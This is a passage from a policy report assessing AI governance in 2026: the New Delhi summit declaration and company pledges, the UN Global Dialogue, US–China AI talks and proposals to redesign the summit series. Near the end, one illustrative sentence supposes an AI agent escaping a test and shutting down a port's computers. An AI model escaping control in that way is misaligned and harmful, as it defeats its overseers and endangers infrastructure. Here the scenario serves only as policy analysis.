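The clearest promise about future conduct is that governments "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty. A single conference would fulfil this promise, and a government that held none could say it was still working on it. In the conclusion, the governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to turning these into "concrete actions", but they don't name any specific actions.

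The governments at Bletchley Park said when they expected to meet again, and the Paris statement listed four later events, but the New Delhi text does not mention a next summit. Switzerland announced that week that it would host one in Geneva, but no government agreed to report there on what it had done.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" (AFP, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). He thought their existence mattered most, and he wanted countries to develop them into binding law. The Montreal Protocol grew stronger over time, but it began with a numerical target for cutting named chemicals. The New Delhi Declaration has no comparable target or duty that a later summit could tighten.

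### Why the number of endorsers varies

Published counts of the endorsers range from 86 to 92, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit and some reports left out international organisations.

| Date | Countries | International organisations | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Soon afterwards | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| Late February | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| April | 90 or 92 | 2 | 92 or 94 |

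Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gives the count for 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it must date from after Bangladesh joined and before they did. It also includes two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports 89 countries and the EU, which fits the late February total if the article left out the UN agency.

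The April figure is less certain. Singh and colleagues give it as more than 92 countries and international organisations in one essay, and as 92 countries plus the two organisations in another. A total of 92 fits the earlier counts more easily, because it requires only one more endorsement.

By any of these counts, support was the widest of any summit in the series. The embassy's list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, but not Nigeria or South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies. Their absence is notable because the summit was meant to represent developing countries.

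### Did weaker wording win the signatures?

A text that all these governments could accept was unlikely to be demanding. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the business consultancy The Asia Group, argues that the preference for non-binding frameworks made it easier for diverse countries to take part. It is harder to tell whether India gave up stronger language to get their support.

Some of the vocabulary changed between the working group and the declaration, which does not contain the word "safety". The working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues write that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing AI systems. The declaration instead welcomes the development of a "Trusted AI Commons" with a similar purpose.

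These changes would have suited Washington. The American delegation said at the summit that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for the global governance of AI. The New Delhi text comes close to meeting the three conditions that American officials had reportedly set in Paris. It mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and it discusses the environment mainly in terms of energy efficiency.

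However, any concession must have come early. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February already had the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" and was almost identical to the final text. India itself also wanted a summit about using AI rather than restraining it, so it might have written much the same text even if nobody had objected to anything stronger.

American and Chinese signatures do not always require such mild language either. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "catastrophic" harm, although the United States had a different president then. More oddly, Britain rejected the Paris statement partly because it was vague on global governance, then endorsed a New Delhi text that covers the subject even less. Britain may have found it easier to sign alongside the United States than without it.

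The wording probably made the American endorsement possible. India is less likely to have given up much to get it, since it seems to have wanted a text of this kind from the start.

### Two pledges from 13 companies

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February in a speech that lasted under four minutes. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he said there were two commitments but then listed four, three of them versions of the same commitment. He asked for the text to be shown on a screen, then called 12 executives to the stage by their first names. He didn't mention a deadline or any way to check the commitments.

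According to The Asia Group, a consultancy, the pledge on usage gives companies until the next summit to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on AI adoption, and the pledge on languages commits them to improving how they test AI systems in different languages, cultures and local contexts. The consultancy names 11 of the 13 signatories. Seven of these, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had also signed the Seoul commitments, and the other four are Indian developers.

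Accounts differ on what the usage pledge requires. Singh and colleagues say the companies agreed to analyse and publish the findings. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* says the companies "will work to generate evidence" for policymakers, while ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* describes a platform for anonymised data. If each company has to publish its own findings, anyone can see which ones have not, but if a joint platform is enough, a company could claim a share of the credit without contributing anything.

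### How the usage pledge compares with Seoul

New Delhi's usage pledge and Seoul's pledge on safety frameworks are both due by the next summit, which gave companies less than nine months after Seoul and gives them 16 after New Delhi. The Seoul text was much more precise about content, because it listed what a company's approach should cover. Accounts of the New Delhi pledge include no comparable list, and Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that companies keep flexibility in choosing tools and methods.

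Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier examples, announces in June 2027 that 40% of its customers' conversations concern work. The finding would be anonymised, aggregated and published on time, but it would do little to help a labour ministry learn which jobs are changing, or a researcher compare Larkfield with a competitor that defines "work" differently.

Outsiders would also find it hard to verify the 40% figure. Anyone can read a safety framework and judge whether it contains thresholds, but only the company has the conversations behind a usage statistic. Privacy is a good reason not to release the conversations. An independent researcher could still examine a sample under confidentiality rules, or the companies could at least agree on common categories.

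The pledge may add very little for some signatories. Anthropic had been publishing studies of how people use its Claude models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. Both can keep the pledge by continuing this work. Companies that had published nothing similar have to do more, so their reports will be the better test of whether the pledge changed anything.

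New Delhi's pledges also cover a much less sensitive subject than Seoul's. A company could keep both pledges, which Fortune called "safety commitments", without revealing how it tests for dangerous capabilities or when it would withhold a model. Statistics on a popular product can even serve as advertising. The less sensitive subject probably made it easier to get signatures, and it complicates any comparison of the two summits' formats. New Delhi shows that a host can obtain a company pledge with a deadline at a huge public event, but the same companies might have refused a new deadline for something they would rather not publish.

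The deadline is the Geneva summit in June 2027, so a company that had published nothing by December 2026 would not yet be late. If companies behave as they did after Seoul, many of the reports will appear in the last few weeks before the summit.

### Testing AI in more languages

The language pledge addresses a real problem. Microsoft Research work cited in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) found that some languages with millions of users appear in only one set of evaluation tests. The paper calls the pledge a massive step forward after years of advocacy by researchers and civil society.

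Tuberculosis is common in India but much rarer in many Western countries, so a medical test written in English for Western users may contain few of the questions that Indian patients would ask. A model could do well on a Hindi translation of that test and still give poor advice about tuberculosis. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project took a better approach than translation when they developed an evaluation called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who told them which terms people use and how long an answer they prefer.

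The pledge's main weakness is that it commits companies to improving their tests but not their models. Larkfield would fulfil it by testing its chatbot in Marathi for the first time, even if it found that 30% of the chatbot's answers about tuberculosis were wrong and kept the result to itself. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want companies to publish detailed results periodically and tell the communities they consulted what has improved. They also want independent evaluators, and note that current schemes for giving researchers access let companies choose who examines their models.

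A more precise pledge could have named the languages, required test results for each one before and after a set date, and let outside researchers repeat the tests. Some work has begun. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced at the summit locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, including Adalat AI, which makes software for courts. Anyone checking the pledge in 2027 could ask those partners what they tested and whether the results are public.

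### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The New Delhi pledges improve on Seoul's in one respect, because they come with a suggested place for companies to report their progress. According to The Asia Group, companies should use established channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The G7 began this process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and used it to write a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

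The G7 finalised the framework in December 2024, and it later launched on the OECD's website. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates* describes it as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" with the code. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and respond to incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. "Checking" overstates this process, which does not include inspections to see whether companies do what they have written. The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025, from organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

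Even so, a common questionnaire has advantages over separate announcements, because readers can compare answers to the same question and notice when a company avoids one. Employees and journalists can also hold a company to practices it has described in public. In January, Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, launched a report on the framework with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Aliya Bhatia, one of the writers calling for independent language tests, works at the Center. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI programme, said that such frameworks provide "a credible mechanism for demonstrating responsible AI practice". That is a reasonable view of what careful companies can do with them, although a careless company can fill in the same form.

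The framework also fits the New Delhi pledges awkwardly. The G7 designed the questions around how developers manage risk, so the original questionnaire had no obvious place for statistics on how customers use AI or for model test scores in Marathi. A company could describe its usage research in general terms without attaching any data.

Political support for the framework may be fading too. The G7 updated it in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit the following month did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The host of the next AI summit could ask every New Delhi signatory to file a report before the summit opens. Until a host does, a company can skip the framework without breaking a clear promise. Partnership on AI's planned tracker may record which companies publish reports, but it could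 not require them to.

### Charters and shared platforms

The declaration refers to a range of voluntary projects. The Global AI Impact Commons gathers examples of useful AI projects, and the Trusted AI Commons is meant to pool tools and tests. Others include a network of scientific institutions, a platform for sharing ways to widen access to AI, and several sets of principles and playbooks.

The main charter, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, promotes access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues. That is roughly a quarter of the number that backed the declaration, which only required them to take note of the charter. The Asia Group describes the charter as "committing nations to expand affordable access", but the declaration calls it voluntary and non-binding.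 The charter would be easier to assess if each endorser had promised something specific, such as a number of hours of computing time for researchers in poorer countries.

The Impact Commons is more concrete. Each entry covers a project's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it needed, all in a standard format. According to its entry, Adalat AI's courtroom software needs only modest resources and suits countries that share a common law tradition. The company is now piloting it in African courts. An official considering a similar project could learn more from such an entry than from a speech about AI for development.

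Singh and colleagues warn that the Commons could become an unreliable archive without active maintenance, a permanent institution and stable funding. They also suggest adding projects that failed or harmed users. This seems important because officials can learn very little about the chance of success from successes alone. If ten courts tried the same software and two benefited, a reader who saw only those two would badly overestimate its value. The criticism is somewhat more credible because Carnegie India, where the researchers work, contributed to the Commons.

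The progress of the Trusted AI Commons is less clear. Governments recognised its "development" in February, which suggests that it was unfinished. In a later joint statement on the website of the Prime Minister's Office, two leaders encouraged institutions to "explore cooperation" through it. This shows continued diplomatic interest, but not that anyone is using the tools. Better evidence would be how many tests the platform has, when they were last updated, and whether developers in countries with few testers of their own have used them.

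### What the $200 billion consists of

The Asia Group, a consultancy, reports that officials confirmed investment commitments of more than $250 billion. Most of this comes from two Indian conglomerates. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. Adding Microsoft's $50 billion and Google's $15 billion to their combined $210 billion would bring the total to $275 billion, but The Asia Group describes Microsoft's sum as a pre-existing commitment and says Google reiterated its pledge. Microsoft's money is also for the whole Global South, not just India.

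The totals are large partly because they cover long periods. If Reliance spent evenly over seven years and Adani over ten, they would together invest about $26 billion a year. The headline pledges don't require even spending, so Adani could leave most of its investment until after 2030 and still be on schedule.

These announcements are still easier to check than most summit promises, because data centres are large, need major electricity connections and appear in company accounts. Reliance planned to open 120 megawatts of capacity in 2026, about 8% of India's total data centre capacity in 2025. Outsiders can check at the end of the year whether the site is running.

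The Indian government's own targets are harder to follow. Singh and colleagues report a goal of 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. The Asia Group reports a plan to double national AI computing capacity within six months by buying 20,000. If 20,000 chips would double the total, India would have about 40,000 by August and would need another 60,000 in the last four months of the year to reach the 100,000 goal. The two figures may cover different kinds of chips or owners, but the targets are useful to outsiders only if they know what to count. It is unclear how much of the promised capacity, public or private, was running by December 2026.

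The summit probably affected the timing of the announcements more than the decisions to invest. India is a cheap place to build data centres, and the government's 2026–27 budget had introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use Indian infrastructure. Singh and colleagues think the budget contributed to some of the announcements.

The organisers also missed a chance to connect two of the summit's outcomes. India endorsed voluntary principles that encourage measuring AI's energy and water efficiency, and companies announced new data centres in India, which has severe water shortages. Singh and colleagues cite a projection that Indian data centres' water use will more than double between 2025 and 2030, to 358 billion litres, and criticise the lack of binding sustainability requirements. The government could have asked investors to publish each new site's water and electricity use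 every year. Companies already need to measure both to run a data centre, and local residents could have compared the figures with what the companies promised.

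## The UN dialogue and the US–China talks of 2026

In 2026, governments also discussed AI in two settings outside the summit series. In July, the United Nations held a meeting in Geneva for every country and published much of what people said. In September and November, the leaders of the United States and China met in private, and the public learned the results from short statements and a television interview.

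### What the UN meeting was for

Governments committed to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the UN General Assembly established it in 2025 in resolution 79/325. The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including at least 60 ministers, and 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations sent representatives, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

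The Dialogue's purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to help close digital divides. It was not meant to produce commitments, and governments can discuss and share simply by attending. It covers only non-military AI.

Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and one of the dialogue's two co-chairs, told reporters beforehand that the aim was to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted to "turn global participation into global action", according to a statement from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026). Neither named a specific step that governments should take.

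### Who could speak, and what outsiders can look up

Governments and other groups could apply to co-chair discussions on four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The United Nations asked groups outside government to put forward a senior representative or equivalent. This suits a large company or an established charity better than a small campaign, though the UN's website had a page on support for participants.

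The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments a two-hour plenary on the first morning and everyone else one hour. If all 163 delegations had spoken in those two hours, each would have had about 44 seconds. Two of the four thematic discussions ran at the same time that afternoon, so a country with one delegate had to miss one of them.

The public record of the meeting is unusually full. The United Nations (2026) streamed it on its web channel, and its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website has a page for all the written submissions. There seem to have been about 1,600 submissions, but that figure comes from a garbled sentence in the automatic transcript of the opening, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

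Anyone quoting from these transcripts should check the video first, because the software may mislabel speakers. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* carries a warning that it is not an official record. In it, a speaker introduces facilitators from the UN's computing centre and its disaster risk office, but the software labels the next speaker as someone from the UN's intellectual property agency. Even so, outsiders can learn far more about who said what than they could about the roundtables at Bletchley Park.

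### The co-chairs' summary

López and her fellow co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, issued a summary in their own names instead of a declaration negotiated by governments. Governments therefore could not delay the text over a sentence they disliked, but they are also not committed to anything in it.

Civil society groups tried to influence the summary. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which had co-hosted one of the civil society events in New Delhi, brought participants together with the co-chairs immediately after the Dialogue, according to its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). GNI's *Civil Society Read Out Report* lists the points that civil society groups thought deserved recognition in the summary and the gaps they had noticed.

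The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
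- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Probably no government would object to any of these areas of convergence, but safety has only a small place among them. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the four themes and had a session of nearly three hours. Guterres had also put safety first among his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Yet none of the areas of convergence is about testing or controlling the most capable models. Delegates may have disagreed about this, or they may have spent the session on other kinds of safety. Reviewing the recordings could settle which.

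### The scientific panel

The UN also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports to the Dialogue every year. Its 40 experts completed a preliminary first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They presented it on the first morning and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

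The panel could be most useful to governments with few AI specialists, which would otherwise depend on companies or richer countries to explain the risks. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* already offers something similar, but far fewer governments take part in it. The UN panel answers to a forum where every government can question it.

The timing in July was poor, though. The panel had an hour to present its report, and the government plenary began straight afterwards. Unless ministers had seen the report earlier, it came too late to affect their prepared speeches. The second session is due in New York in May 2027 under new co-chairs. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the meeting's consultations and structure. That seems sensible,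 since scientists could then influence the agenda before governments write their speeches.

### Is it useful to have everyone in the room?

The main argument for universal membership is that AI affects countries that have no say in how companies develop it, including the 119 that belonged to none of the main AI initiatives before the Paris summit. People in those countries can lose jobs to AI or become targets of sexual deepfakes, a problem that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, raised at the opening. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other ways to cooperate become fewer.

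One objection is that most of those 163 delegations have little influence over the companies that build the most capable models. Even if they all agreed on a limit for dangerous capabilities, it would change very little unless the United States and China accepted it. Governments and companies have also reached no consensus on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). Talking may narrow these differences, but the Dialogue has no procedure for settling them.

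American opposition makes this worse. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and the American delegation took a similar position in New Delhi that month. In November Trump was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

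This is a rather weak complaint about the Dialogue itself, because the Dialogue cannot regulate anyone. It makes more sense as a worry about what the UN might try later. A government whose companies lead the field could reasonably fear that 190 others would vote to slow those companies down. Whatever the motive, the UN is unlikely to get a promise about frontier AI from the country with most of the leading developers.

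### What Washington and Beijing reported in September

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety, Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But a Brookings briefing for a July meeting described a widening divide between the two countries at that summer's AI summits.

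The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own list of results.

AI is seventh on China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American version, a White House fact sheet. The two accounts largely agree.

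| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | Not mentioned; the text uses "AI" |

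The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it is a reminder that there was no joint text. Where the lists differ, outsiders cannot tell which is right. Neither account gives much detail about the AI talks. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details".

It is unclear whether the November meeting happened. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had announced the launch of the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He could have meant a new session or only the arrangement made in September. A photo caption published on 24 November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. A one-sentence statement from either government giving the date and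 attendees would have resolved the uncertainty.

### The agreement that only Bessent described

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives a second version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

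A promise that humans must take part in "any" military decision would bar a drone from choosing by itself to fire on a truck, but a promise that covers only "major" operations might allow it.

Neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military AI. The account uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan to stabilise relations, but presents the remark about AI as Xi's own.

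Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described without wanting it in writing. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific military commitment. The Chinese wording slightly favours the second explanation. So do China's years of public support for human control of military AI, which gave it little reason to hide an agreement on it.

Even if Bessent was right, the promise leaves a lot open. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. If an AI system proposed 200 targets an hour and one officer had to approve each of them, the officer would have 18 seconds per target and would probably approve nearly all of them. A human would be "involved", but most people would hesitate to call this human control.

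### The five questions

The table applies the test for a checkable commitment to the American and Chinese promises and to the most definite promise from the UN process, which is to meet again.

| Promise | Who? | Will do what? | By when? | Shown by what public evidence? | Checked by whom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China AI dialogue | Both governments | Hold the next exchange | November 2026 | None required | Nobody outside the talks |
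| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Set up a line of communication | No date | None required | Each government can test it |
| Humans in military decisions | Both governments, according to Bessent | Keep a human involved, at least in major operations | No date | None | Nobody |
| Military crisis communication | Both armed forces | Conclude a memorandum | "As soon as possible" | The memorandum, if they publish it | Nobody outside the talks |
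| Second UN Dialogue | The UN | Hold a session in New York | May 2027 | The session | Anyone |

Only the UN's promise, by far the least important of the five, passes the whole test, as the promise of another meeting did at Bletchley Park.

The test is a little too strict for the promise of an incident channel, which is useful if the other government can check it, even when the public cannot. American officials can check it by calling their Chinese counterparts and seeing whether anyone answers.

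If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down the computers at a Chinese port, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A call from Washington with technical details could prevent a dangerous mistake, and it would not matter much whether journalists knew about it. But as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In this example, the US government could stay silent without breaking any promise it has published.

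Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping the channel voluntary and limiting it to technical information about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. Officials would exchange routine messages so that the line was already working when they needed it, and would handle clearly hostile acts by either state through other channels. Governments would probably be more willing to admit an accident under these rules. But in the first few hours, when a call would help most, they may not know whether they are dealing with an accident or an attack.

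They would also have to believe what they heard. In the interview about military AI, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week.

The military promise is harder to check than the channel, even for the two governments. A missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target. Each side would have to rely on spies, or on inspections of military software that neither is likely to allow.

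### A public record or powerful signatories

The UN Dialogue and the US–China talks both failed to produce checkable promises about AI, but for different reasons. Governments had never asked the Dialogue in Geneva for commitments, so its size and openness were not the reason it produced none, though they might well have made commitments harder to reach if governments had tried. The United States and China, the two countries whose restraint would matter most, were able to discuss military AI, which the UN process excludes. Privacy may have made that conversation easier, but it doesn't explain why they published so little afterwards.

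In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Outsiders could not verify that promise either, but they could quote it, and a later government would have to contradict its predecessor's published words to abandon it. By contrast, Trump or Xi could drop the agreement Bessent described by saying that Bessent had misunderstood.

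Other countries lose the most from the private format of the US–China talks. A country near a conflict between the two powers would have good reason to care whether humans controlled their weapons, but it had no part in the talks and has no text to hold either power to. At the UN, that country could speak on the record, but neither power has to respond.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could remove much of the doubt by publishing the same sentence about military AI in both countries' accounts. This would not require an inspector, a treaty or a larger meeting.

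## Proposals for redesign and the plans for Geneva in 2027

In January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed that a summit try to combine the UN's breadth with small negotiations among the leading AI powers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, organised the work, and people who had run the earlier summits contributed at a workshop. The memo has 30 authors, who did not all agree with every recommendation.

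### A small track and a broad one

The first track would deal with advanced AI, roughly what the Bletchley Park hosts called frontier AI. Its members would negotiate the main declarations, choose future hosts and set the track's agenda. The second track would cover AI's public benefits and effects on society. The host would set this track's agenda and could invite many more countries.

Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing first-track members by criteria such as AI capability, expert talent and legal authority over leading developers. They name 16 possible members: the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Britain, the United Arab Emirates, the European Union and five EU countries. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

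All 16 proposed first-track members were at Bletchley Park, but the other 13 governments there, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, would lose their place in the main negotiations. The first track would have no African or Latin American members. It would also exclude Switzerland, and only first-track members could bid to host, so under a strict reading of the plan Geneva could not have held the next summit. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues, so that the major AI powers will attend, and few countries fit that description better than Switzerland.

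The main drawback of this design is a loss of legitimacy. Velasco and colleagues accept that critics could call the first track a small club of rich countries. They also concede that separating advanced AI from the rest of the field may be artificial. For example, a model that answers questions about tuberculosis in Marathi might also help someone make a weapon.

They point out that Bletchley Park and Seoul already had something like two tracks, with a larger meeting of ministers and a smaller one of leaders. But China was absent from both leaders' sessions, which weakens the precedent. A first track with both the United States and China could produce a far more valuable agreement, but it could also easily end without one.

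### A secretariat and hosts that plan together

The memo compares three ways to staff the summits. Each host can do almost everything itself, as G7 hosts do, or a permanent international office can take over. The third option, which Velasco and colleagues prefer, is a small core team that stays for several summits while each host adds its own people.

At the Paris summit, nobody had the job of reporting which companies had met the deadline from Seoul. A core team could have reported this on the opening morning.

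Such an office need not cost much. Three staff at 200,000 Swiss francs each per year would cost 600,000 francs, a tenth of what Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva. Deciding who would own the office is harder. The OECD could house it, but China is not a member. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, so it might well oppose a UN office too. The *International AI Safety Report* has a secretariat without any treaty, but that secretariat helps scientists summarise evidence, and governments may be less willing to support one that records which of them broke a promise.

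Velasco and colleagues also propose that the previous, current and next hosts plan together, as the G20's "troika" does. The three would follow a multi-year roadmap, which a committee of first-track members would keep up to date. This would require little beyond officials' time, and a new host would inherit contacts and experience.

However, a troika probably would not have kept safety on the agenda in Paris. Its members would have been South Korea, France and India, and two of them wanted a broader summit. Under the memo's plan, France would also have kept the final say over what its summit produced. The hosts would need to agree in advance that certain items, such as a report on earlier pledges, appear at every summit, whatever its main theme.

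The last part of the plan is an interim meeting between the annual summits, where ministers and technical experts from the core group would review progress and new scientific findings. After the Paris summit, Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main co-authors, argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* that the world needed a summit every six months because companies had begun releasing new models every quarter. The gap between summits has instead grown, from under seven months before Seoul to about nine before Paris, 12 before New Delhi and 16 before Geneva.

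Extra meetings would burden governments with few AI officials and would create a two-tier system if only the core group could attend. Velasco and colleagues also warn that frequent summits can become repetitive. But the rush of safety frameworks around the Seoul deadline suggests that a second deadline might have produced a few more. An online session would be enough to serve as that deadline.

### What governments had adopted by July 2026

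In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series had grown in size and participation but still ran informally. The table compares the original proposals with the situation 18 months later.

| Proposal in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly adopted, with hosts announced through 2028 |
| Separate tracks for advanced AI and public interest | Still a recommendation |
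| Semi-permanent secretariat | Not adopted; arrangements remain ad hoc |
| Agenda planned by three successive hosts | Not adopted; each host still drives its own |
| Interim technical meetings | Still a recommendation |

Even the partial success does not follow the memo closely. Under the memo's proposal, first-track countries would vote on competing bids, and hosting would rotate between regions. Hickok and colleagues complained in March 2026 that there was still no transparent process for selecting hosts. Governments that want to host have their own reasons to announce it early, so the memo may not have influenced the timing.

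The update argues that greater public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI. The New Delhi summit partly supports this concern, since its declaration contained almost nothing about frontier AI. But the Indian government wanted a summit about using AI, and a separate track for frontier AI would have helped only if India had agreed to run one.

### Shared rooms instead of parallel panels

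Hickok and colleagues argue that civil society groups now speak at many summit sessions, but that governments negotiate elsewhere and the groups have little influence on the agenda or the outcome. They call this a "participation paradox" and propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners would deliberate together.

They also want a defined route from public input to the final text, and ask organisers to learn from NETmundial and other internet meetings. Their essay does not specify the steps. For example, the host could publish a draft declaration in March, and a trade union could propose that companies report how many jobs they replace with AI. The drafters would have to answer in writing by May, and ministers would receive both the proposal and the answer before they meet. If the proposal were rejected, the union would know who had rejected it and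 why.

This would take months of officials' time, and people from poorer countries would need money for travel and translation. Someone would also have to decide who speaks for civil society, which can mean anything from a global charity to a village health group. The strongest objection is that negotiators may fear looking weak in front of an audience of campaigners and bargain in private instead, which could leave the official session with nothing to decide.

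Hickok and colleagues want people outside government and industry to help set agendas and make decisions, which conflicts directly with a restricted first track. Under the Oxford plan, companies would have at least observer status in the negotiations on advanced AI, while most civil society input would go to the second track. Hickok and colleagues would have good reason to see the first track as the old arrangement with formal membership.

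A partial compromise would give a few civil society groups the same status as the companies. Governments could still settle the last disputed sentences privately, but only after publishing a draft and answering comments. Hickok and colleagues might find this inadequate because civil society would still have no share in the decision. But it would at least end the strange practice of letting the firms under discussion listen to a track while excluding their critics.

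Despite this dispute, both groups want an agenda that lasts longer than one summit, some kind of secretariat, and a way to track promises. They would all benefit personally from a more predictable series, since they advise on it or attend it. Their agreement is still some evidence in favor of these changes, because the two groups see the summits so differently.

### Who should check the promises

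In *Building Momentum*, written the week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised to track past and future summit commitments and to use two UN meetings in July 2026 to discuss progress with others. It also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

This pledge is rather weak when judged by the five questions for a checkable commitment. It names the organisation responsible, but gives no date for publishing results and no rule for deciding whether a signatory has kept its word. Partnership on AI could fulfil it with a spreadsheet that only its staff can see. A public table with a link to the evidence for each entry would be much more useful.

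Some of the organisation's members are AI companies whose promises it would assess. Their membership could help it get information, but it also gives readers a reason to want the scoring rules in advance. Staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind, both of which signed in Seoul, spoke at its New Delhi event.

The alternatives have their own problems.

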